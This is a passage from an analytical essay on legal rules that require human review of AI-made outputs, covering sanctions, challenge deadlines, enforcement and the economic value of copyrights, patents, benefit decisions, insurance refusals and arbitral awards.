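A better rule for mass decisions would put the burden of proof on the organisation. If the law or a contract requires a person to review a refusal, a court should assume that no review took place unless the organisation can produce a record of it. Organisations that do carry out the reviews would only have to keep a log of them.

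### Whom the sanction hurts

A sanction works best if it falls on whoever could have involved a human or told the truth about whether one was involved. For pictures and patents, that is usually the person who claims the right. An artist who loses the copyright in the machine-made parts of a picture should never have had it. The loss is harsher on a publisher who bought the picture in good faith, but the publisher can demand a guarantee from the artist and sue her if it proves false.

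Losing an undeserved right does not deter people who would have had no right if they had been honest, so they need to face an additional penalty. A copyright fine of up to $2,500 is too low to deter them, especially as the authorities have to prove that the applicant knew the claim was false. Losing an entire patent is a much more serious threat, because a company that overclaims the molecule may also lose its legitimate patent on the weekly dose.

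When an agency grants a benefit without an official's review, the agency is at fault, so the claimant should keep the benefit. The agency could be fined instead, but taxpayers would pay the fine, and German data protection law does not allow such fines against public authorities in most cases. A regulator can still order an agency to stop using the system or to have officials decide refused claims again. Private companies are easier to fine, and a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR can cost them up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

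Refusals need both kinds of sanction. The claimant should get a fresh decision from a person, but that alone would do little to deter an insurer that expects 5% of patients to appeal. If the lack of human review came to light only in those appeals, and each refusal saved the insurer $135, the penalty for each exposed case would have to exceed $2,700 to make the practice unprofitable. A court could achieve a similar deterrent by ordering the insurer to reopen all the refusals it made in the same way.

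Arbitral awards are the most difficult case. Setting aside an award that the arbitrator never read punishes the winner, who did nothing wrong, but fining the arbitrator instead leaves the loser bound by a decision that no person made. Many arbitration laws let a court send an award back to the tribunal to remedy a defect. When the arbitrator hasn't read the award, the sensible course would be for a different arbitrator to decide the case on the existing file and for the first to repay her fee.

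| Outcome | Sanction that fits best | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | No copyright in the machine-made parts, and a substantial fine for a knowing lie | The artist, and sometimes a buyer |
| Patent | Loss of the claims nobody conceived, or of the whole patent after a deliberate lie | The owner and its investors |
| Benefit granted | The grant stands, and a regulator acts against the agency | The agency |
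| Benefit or insurance claim refused | A new decision by a person, with similar refusals reopened and a fine for private operators | The agency or insurer |
| Arbitral award | A new decision on the same file, at the first arbitrator's expense | The arbitrator, though both sides lose time |

### Who can object, and for how long

The time people have to object that a required human was missing varies widely. The losing side in an arbitration generally has three months to ask a court to set the award aside, under both American federal law and the United Nations model law. A German benefit claimant normally has one month to object to a refusal. But someone sued for patent infringement can argue that there was no human inventor even in the patent's nineteenth year, and a defendant in a copyright case can dispute authorship decades after the artist's death.

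Outsiders have fewer options if nobody has sued them. The Copyright Office can cancel a registration on its own initiative, but Chauvet and Mottahed note that it generally does not consider requests from anyone except the claimant named on the certificate. Outsiders can bring a broad challenge to an American patent at the patent office only in the first nine months after it issues. After that, a competitor who doubts the inventor's oath usually has to wait for a dispute that a court will hear.

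The best argument for time limits is that people come to rely on their rights and that evidence disappears. A family that has received housing benefit for three years has spent it, and the official who might remember the claim has left the job. An honest illustrator could lose a case in 2060 because she no longer has the sketches that would prove her authorship.

An owner can easily conceal that no human validated an outcome. If the time limit for challenging the right runs from the date of the grant, a dishonest owner only has to keep quiet until it expires, but if it runs from the day the challenger finds out, it may never expire.

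The case of Randall Rentsch, one of the Cigna patients, shows how much it matters when a time limit starts. Cigna refused his claim in February 2018, and he sued in July 2023. He alleged that he had learned about PxDx from ProPublica's article, although Cigna had mentioned it in a letter to him in 2016. His claim for benefits was too late under his plan's three-year limit. His claim under California law also failed, because the letter would have alerted a reasonable person. But his claim that Cigna had breached its duties in running the plan survived, because the three-year limit for that claim runs from actual knowledge, and receiving a letter does not prove that he knew.

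Patent law in Germany and Britain offers a possible compromise. A person generally has two years from the grant of a patent to claim that it belongs to her, but the limit does not protect an owner who knew he was not entitled to it. Legislators could apply the same exception to rights granted without the required human validation. Once the time limit had passed, a right could be challenged only if its owner had lied about the validation, not if he had made a mistake. However, a dishonest owner could prevent a challenge by selling the right to an innocent buyer.

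This compromise suits copyright better than patents. If a machine-made picture of a lighthouse keeps a copyright it should not have, other people can still make their own pictures of lighthouses. A patent on a machine-made malaria drug stops others from selling the drug, so the public loses far more if the challenge comes too late. A patent's shorter term also limits how long the uncertainty can last. For refusals and awards, the time limit should run from when the affected person could reasonably have discovered that nobody had reviewed the case, with a cut-off after a few years.

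### Is an unenforceable requirement worse than none?

The objection that a human requirement penalises candour is strongest if few companies are caught lying. Suppose 100 companies each have a valuable molecule that an AI system conceived. Sixty admit it and get no patent. The other forty name a chemist as the inventor, and challengers expose two of them. The rule has kept 62 molecules free for anyone to make, which is what its defenders want, but 38 companies that lied have monopolies. Some of the sixty honest companies will probably then name a human inventor for their next AI-conceived molecule.

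A requirement that exists only on paper can also do harm by making people less careful. A patient who believes that a doctor examined her claim may be less likely to appeal. If Cigna had told patients that a computer had compared two codes, more than 5% might have objected.

But abolishing the requirement would also have helped Cigna. The patients' lawsuit depends on a promise that a doctor would decide and on a state law requiring the same. Without them, signing 50 refusals in ten seconds would have been legal. A court can apply a rule once the facts come out, even if nobody has enforced it for ten years.

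Whether the facts about human validation come out depends largely on how many people know them. Cigna's practice involved many employees, and former doctors and executives talked to reporters. Large organisations also need records to manage their staff, and Cigna's own scorecards became the best evidence against it. An artist working alone with an image generator has no colleagues who could report her, and she keeps only the records she wants. The requirement is therefore easiest to enforce for mass decisions and hardest for individual pictures, with patents somewhere in between.

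A badly enforced requirement seems better than none for decisions by agencies and insurers, and legislators can improve it by requiring records and putting the burden of proof on the operator. It is probably a little better than none for pictures too, because the law has to draw a line somewhere and an occasional undeserved copyright does limited harm. Patents are the hardest case to judge. Unless patent owners have to keep their transcripts, stricter examination of obviousness would do more than the requirement to keep machine-made inventions free for anyone to use.

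The requirement is now largely unenforceable in arbitration, but it could be made enforceable at fairly low cost. LaPaglia had only his suspicions that his arbitrator had used ChatGPT, but an arbitrator who uses the American Arbitration Association's service works on the association's own platform. The parties could agree in advance that the association will record when she opened each submission and how long she spent on it, and release that record if one side challenges the award. The record would expose an arbitrator who signed without opening the file, but it would not reveal her reasoning, which arbitrators have good grounds to keep confidential.

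## What the requirement does to the value of AI outputs

An owner who honestly meets a human validation requirement has to spend time or money on it, and will do so only if the right is worth more than that. The right's value depends on how useful the output is without it.

### Three kinds of value

Use value comes from the output itself. A picture illustrates a menu and a drug kills parasites, whoever made them. Exclusivity is the power to stop others from copying the output, which lets an owner charge for it. Legal certainty is the confidence that an output or a right will survive a challenge.

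An AI-generated picture of a lighthouse looks just as good on a book cover as a painted one, so it keeps its use value for a publisher. But the publisher loses exclusivity, because a rival may put the same picture on his own book. If an artist reworked part of the picture, the publisher also lacks certainty, because nobody can tell her in advance exactly which parts she can protect.

A malaria drug that no human conceived still cures patients, but competitors may sell it too. If the company obtained a patent anyway by naming a chemist as the inventor, it has exclusivity for now but very little certainty of keeping it.

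Exclusivity is irrelevant to a housing benefit decision because nobody wants to copy it. The tenant needs to receive the money and to know that she can keep it. If the statute makes an official's approval a precondition, an automatic grant gives her the money without that assurance.

The value of an arbitral award depends most heavily on certainty. Without an arbitrator, the award is only a forecast, which may help the two sides settle but gives the winner no means to collect. Even an arbitrator's signature does not always secure certainty. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. A human arbitrator had decided the case alone, but the arbitrator's AI tool had invented every legal citation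 in the award. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the court considered whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure that the parties chose, and did not object to the use of AI as such. The false citations were the kind of proof that LaPaglia lacked, but a badly reviewed award with genuine citations would probably have survived.

| Output without the required human | Use | Exclusivity | Legal certainty |
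|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Unchanged | None in the machine-made parts | Weak where human and machine parts mix |
| Invention | Unchanged | None, unless the owner can keep it secret | Weak for any patent the owner obtains |
| Benefit granted | The money arrives | Irrelevant | Depends on the statute and the repayment rules |
| Arbitral award | A forecast | Irrelevant | Almost none |

### A price on rights

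Suppose an output is worth 500 to its owner with a legal right and 200 without one, and the human work needed to obtain the right costs 100. The right adds 300, so the owner pays for the work and ends up with a net value of 400. If the output were worth only 280 with the right, the right would add 80, less than the work costs, so the owner would keep the unprotected output, worth 200.

In general, let *V* be the value of an output with a right, *U* its value without one, and *h* the cost of the human work. An honest owner pays for that work only when *V* − *U* > *h*, so the requirement acts as a price on rights. Both outputs in the example still get used, but the owner can exclude other people from only one.

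The cost of human validation matters much more when outputs are nearly free to make. An illustrator who spends a week on a drawing has already done the human work, but a company might generate 10,000 pictures in an afternoon. Suppose a right would add 300 to the value of each of 50 pictures, 80 to each of another 950, and 1 to each of the remaining 9,000. If rights cost nothing, the company will claim all 10,000. If validation costs 100 per picture, it will claim only the first 50, and everyone else may copy the other 9,950.

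The company has given up rights worth 85,000 to it, but much of that is no loss to society, because the money would have come from people who can now use the pictures for free. Society may even gain. If a café owner would use a picture but not pay the licence fee, copyright keeps her from using it, even though another copy would cost nobody anything. Economists call this a deadweight loss. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) argues on this ground that copyright should cover only a person's own edits, arrangements and additions, so that a small human contribution cannot put everything the machine produced under copyright.

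The 5,000 that the company spends on human work is a real cost, and it is wasted if the work improves nothing. In that case, a government fee of 100 per right would limit the number of rights just as well, and the public would keep the money. This is a strong objection to any rule that grants copyright to someone who merely looks at a picture and approves it. It is weaker against the American rule, which requires an owner to add her own expression and gives her a right only in what she adds.

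For inventions, the owner often cannot pay the price afterwards, except by finding a way to change what the machine proposed.

The requirement costs dishonest owners much less. If courts expose one false claim in twenty, an owner who lies about the output worth 500 has a 5% chance of losing 300, an expected cost of 15. For the output worth 280, the expected cost is 4. Without a further penalty, such an owner would claim all 10,000 pictures.

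### Whether buyers pay for a human hand

The example assumes that human work adds nothing to use value. If buyers preferred things that people helped make, owners would pay for human work even without a legal requirement.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in a small market for computer games. People improved simple games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI system wrote the instructions, with only one attempt and no chance to test the result. Buyers stated how much of their bonus they would give up to play the improved game for at least a minute instead of the basic one. In the first study, they offered an average of $0.47 for games made from the AI's instructions and $0.37 for games made from people's instructions. Buyers also offered less for games by 180 people with creative jobs, including game developers, than for the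 AI's games.

Telling buyers whether a person or the AI had designed a game made no detectable difference to the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Buyers who had not been told could not guess who the designer was. They gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being a person's work, and the human games 58%. The human designers had expected to beat the AI, amateurs by 9 cents and professionals by 17.

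The people in this experiment did far more than approve a finished product, and buyers still paid less for their games. But the games cost cents and lasted about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann are also unsure how far the result extends to markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

Experiments that ask people for opinions instead of money usually find that they rate AI work lower. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. In another experiment, 565 people liked identical paintings less, and found them less beautiful and meaningful, when they were labeled as AI-made. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to attribute pictures they like to humans, regardless of the actual source, but it has no data on what they would buy.

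Both results could be true. Few people care who designed a game they will play for a minute, but someone choosing a painting for her living room may care a great deal who made it. A reliable label would let her pay extra for human work, whether or not the machine-made alternative had copyright.

### What the British consultation found

When the UK government consulted on section 9(3), the British copyright in works without a human author, it looked for evidence that owning machine-made works matters economically. The whole consultation received 11,520 responses, but fewer than half the respondents answered the questions on this copyright.

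The 78% majority against it in the online survey is weak evidence of economic effects. Most responses to the consultation reflected the views of right holders and the creative industries, and many people copied or adapted template answers. Respondents were also reporting what they wanted the law to be rather than what they would lose.

Only 34% of respondents answered a separate question about how repeal would affect their own organisation. Of those, 41% expected a minor or significant negative effect, or about 14% of everyone surveyed. The 41% is a larger minority than the 78% figure would suggest, but it is poor evidence of lost income, because the most common worry in the written answers was that repeal would cause confusion, and several people preferred reform.

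Few respondents offered numbers, and those were often guesses. One respondent from the creative technology sector reasoned that if AI contributed 20–30% of output in gaming or publishing, removing protection could disrupt those markets and reduce licensing income. The government pointed out that this share might include works that people make with AI assistance, which would keep their copyright. Others gave equally speculative figures for how much the protection would help the British AI industry to grow.

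OpenAI, which claims no copyright in its models' outputs, said that repeal would not affect it, but a games studio that fills its backgrounds with generated scenery might say that it would be affected. The government observed that the United States and China have no special protection of this kind and attract more investment in AI than Britain does. Many other factors explain that investment, so the comparison shows only that a country can attract it without the protection.

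Hardly anyone seems to have built a business on section 9(3), as one would expect when courts have scarcely tested the right. A clear and dependable right might still be valuable. Some respondents proposed a right lasting two to ten years, to match the small effort a generated work takes. This would put the pictures in the public domain sooner but do little to limit the number of rights, because the company with 10,000 pictures would still pay nothing for each one. If most pictures earn their money in the first few years, the company would lose little from a term of ten years instead of fifty.

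### More books and less for each writer

The American book market suggests that ending copyright in machine-made works would not spare human artists from competing with them, though many people who answered the British consultation hoped it would. Purely machine-written text has no copyright in the United States, yet NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports that new e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025.

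In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel find AI text in more than half of the books released in 2025. The average book got worse, judging by how many readers rated it, but readers still gained because the larger supply included more books that people wanted to read. The study estimates that AI books raised consumer surplus, the difference between what readers would have paid and what they did pay, by 7% in 2025. If average quality had fallen without an increase in the number of books, readers would have been 13% worse off, according to the NBER summary of the study.

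Writers seem to have done less well. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to daily sales. Books in which AI wrote more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of the sample and earned 11% of the revenue in their first three months on sale. By the second quarter of 2026, they accounted for about a fifth of the sample's sales.

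Revenue per book, measured over the same period around each book's release, fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres, even for books with no detected AI text. It rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, where AI text had spread least. This pattern is what one would expect if AI books were taking sales from human writers, though readers' tastes may also have changed, and eight genres are too few to rule that out. Total sales are weaker evidence. From early 2023 to early 2026, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, but the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so both figures start from almost nothing, and older titles that sell an occasional copy raise the number of books more than the revenue.

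Illustrators had a similar experience on Pixiv, a platform for anime and manga-style art. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied artists who mostly did not adopt AI and found that illustrators posted significantly less after a prominent image generator appeared. Comic artists were less affected, since a comic needs a consistent style from one panel to the next. Viewers also bookmarked fewer illustrations. Uploads fell most among people who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon.

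A human authorship requirement did not stop sellers from publishing large numbers of machine-made books. Sellers can earn money in the first weeks, before anybody thinks of copying the books. None of the 14,419 novels came with a statement about whether it contained AI text, so a potential copier couldn't know which ones were free to copy. Full copyright might have led to even more machine-made books, but nobody seems to have measured how many more. The requirement helps writers more by leaving the owner of 10,000 generated novels with few rights to assert against the next person who writes a similar one.

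### Patents and secrets

The same reasoning about price applies to inventions, where much more money is at stake. In *Patents after the Invention Machine*, De Rassenfosse (2026) argues that when a machine can produce candidate inventions cheaply, patents risk rewarding companies for inventions that would have appeared anyway. He makes an exception for industries such as pharmaceuticals, where turning an idea into a product remains very expensive. In a Stanford working paper, Wang (2025) objects to excluding AI inventions from patents partly because "synthetic creativity is not cheap". Both can be right about different inventions. Generating one more molecule may cost very little even if the system that generates it was very expensive to build, and a company that expects no patents may never build the system.

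Good evidence on patents for AI-assisted inventions is scarce. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, followed 2,600 listed American companies. Companies that installed AI products later obtained more patents than those that had not yet installed them, and other inventors cited these patents more often. The effect was no stronger in larger companies. Adopters also hired more first-time inventors and spent more on research, so people who could meet the conception requirement seem to have worked with the AI. But the study covers patents applied for between 2011 and 2021, before current generative AI, and its sample of listed companies cannot show how AI affects patenting at small start-ups.

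The San Francisco Fed's *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) reports that a company's value rises by $71 million on average after an AI patent. These patents cover AI technology, and investors are reacting to the invention and the patent together, so the figure does not show how much value would remain if the company had the invention without the patent.

Some owners can keep an invention secret instead of patenting it. Suppose an AI system devises a manufacturing process that is worth 500 with a patent, 420 if the company can keep it secret, and 200 if competitors copy it. A patent adds only 80 over secrecy, so an honest owner will not spend 100 on the human work, and the public never learns how the process works. Secrecy is of little use for a drug that any laboratory can analyse, and of no use for a picture.

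NCSES's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) reports that American companies, even those that do research, already rate trade secrets as more important than patents for protecting their intellectual property. Digital Science's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* notes that some AI developers also tend to prefer trade secrets, and that OpenAI filed only 27 US patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic filed 7. Neither source concerns inventions that a machine conceived, and no published study seems to have measured whether the human requirement pushes companies towards secrecy.

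Secrecy is also a riskier way to keep an output exclusive. It gives no protection against a competitor who finds the same thing independently, which could happen within days if both companies use the same public model. Beck Reed Riden's *Who Owns an AI Generated Trade Secret* describes a hypothetical in which AI agents find a promising compound nobody told them to look for, and notes that no court has yet decided who would own such a trade secret.

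### What it costs to keep the arbitrator

Arbitration has the most direct figures on what AI can save while a person still makes the decision. The American Arbitration Association advertises that AI makes resolving documents-only construction disputes 35–45% cheaper and 20–25% faster, with a human arbitrator issuing every award.

These are the association's own numbers, and they are hard to reconcile with others. It had earlier projected savings of 30–50% in cost and 25–30% in time, according to Aceris Law's *AI Construction Arbitrator* (2025). Akin Gump's *AI Arbitrator Launched by the AAA-ICDR* reports that an award takes 30 to 45 days, compared with 60 to 75 in the ordinary procedure, and attributes the smaller percentages to trials. Those times would be a reduction of 40–50%. Quinn Emanuel noted that the service had issued no award by March 2026, so any savings claimed before then did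 not come from completed cases.

Even if the savings figures are accurate, they compare an arbitrator who has AI with one who does not. The cost of the human requirement is the difference in cost between an arbitrator with AI and AI alone. Suppose an ordinary case costs $10,000 and the AI service brings this down to $6,000. Removing the arbitrator would then save less than another $6,000, since the parties would still have to pay fees and prepare documents. That is a modest price for an award that a court will enforce in a $100,000 dispute, but an unreasonable one for a $3,000 claim. Aceris Law notes that the arbitration laws of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, like French law, require arbitrators to be natural persons, so an award made without a human arbitrator could be worth very little there.

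### Who pays for the human

Critics say that the requirement favours whoever can afford reviewers. This is mostly wrong for pictures, because an illustrator can make the human contribution herself by drawing, without paying anyone. The criticism is more plausible for inventions. A company with 200 chemists can have them modify many machine-made molecules so that each has a human inventor, while a start-up has to choose a few. If each right is worth more than the work needed to obtain it, the cost of that work does not stop a rich company from collecting thousands of them.

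Dropping the requirement might not help the start-up, however. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that wealthy organisations might use AI to build dense patent portfolios across whole areas of technology. A start-up would probably rather compete with a company that has 200 chemists than with one that can use a data centre to claim a million molecules.

With benefits, the agency pays for the official's approval but the tenant gets the value, so the price of approval no longer separates valuable rights from trivial ones. An agency short of money may avoid spending the 100 even when the decision is worth 500 to the tenant, usually by letting claims wait. If compulsory approval delayed each of the 85,000 clear claims in the earlier example by a month, tenants would receive €34 million a month late. Back pay would eventually cover the missing money, but it wouldn't undo an eviction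 notice or a loan that a tenant took out in the meantime. Benefits also don't carry the risk of a flood of exclusive rights, since one tenant's entitlement takes nothing from another tenant unless the budget is fixed. The delay therefore has to be justified by the mistakes that officials correct, and they may well correct very few in clear claims.
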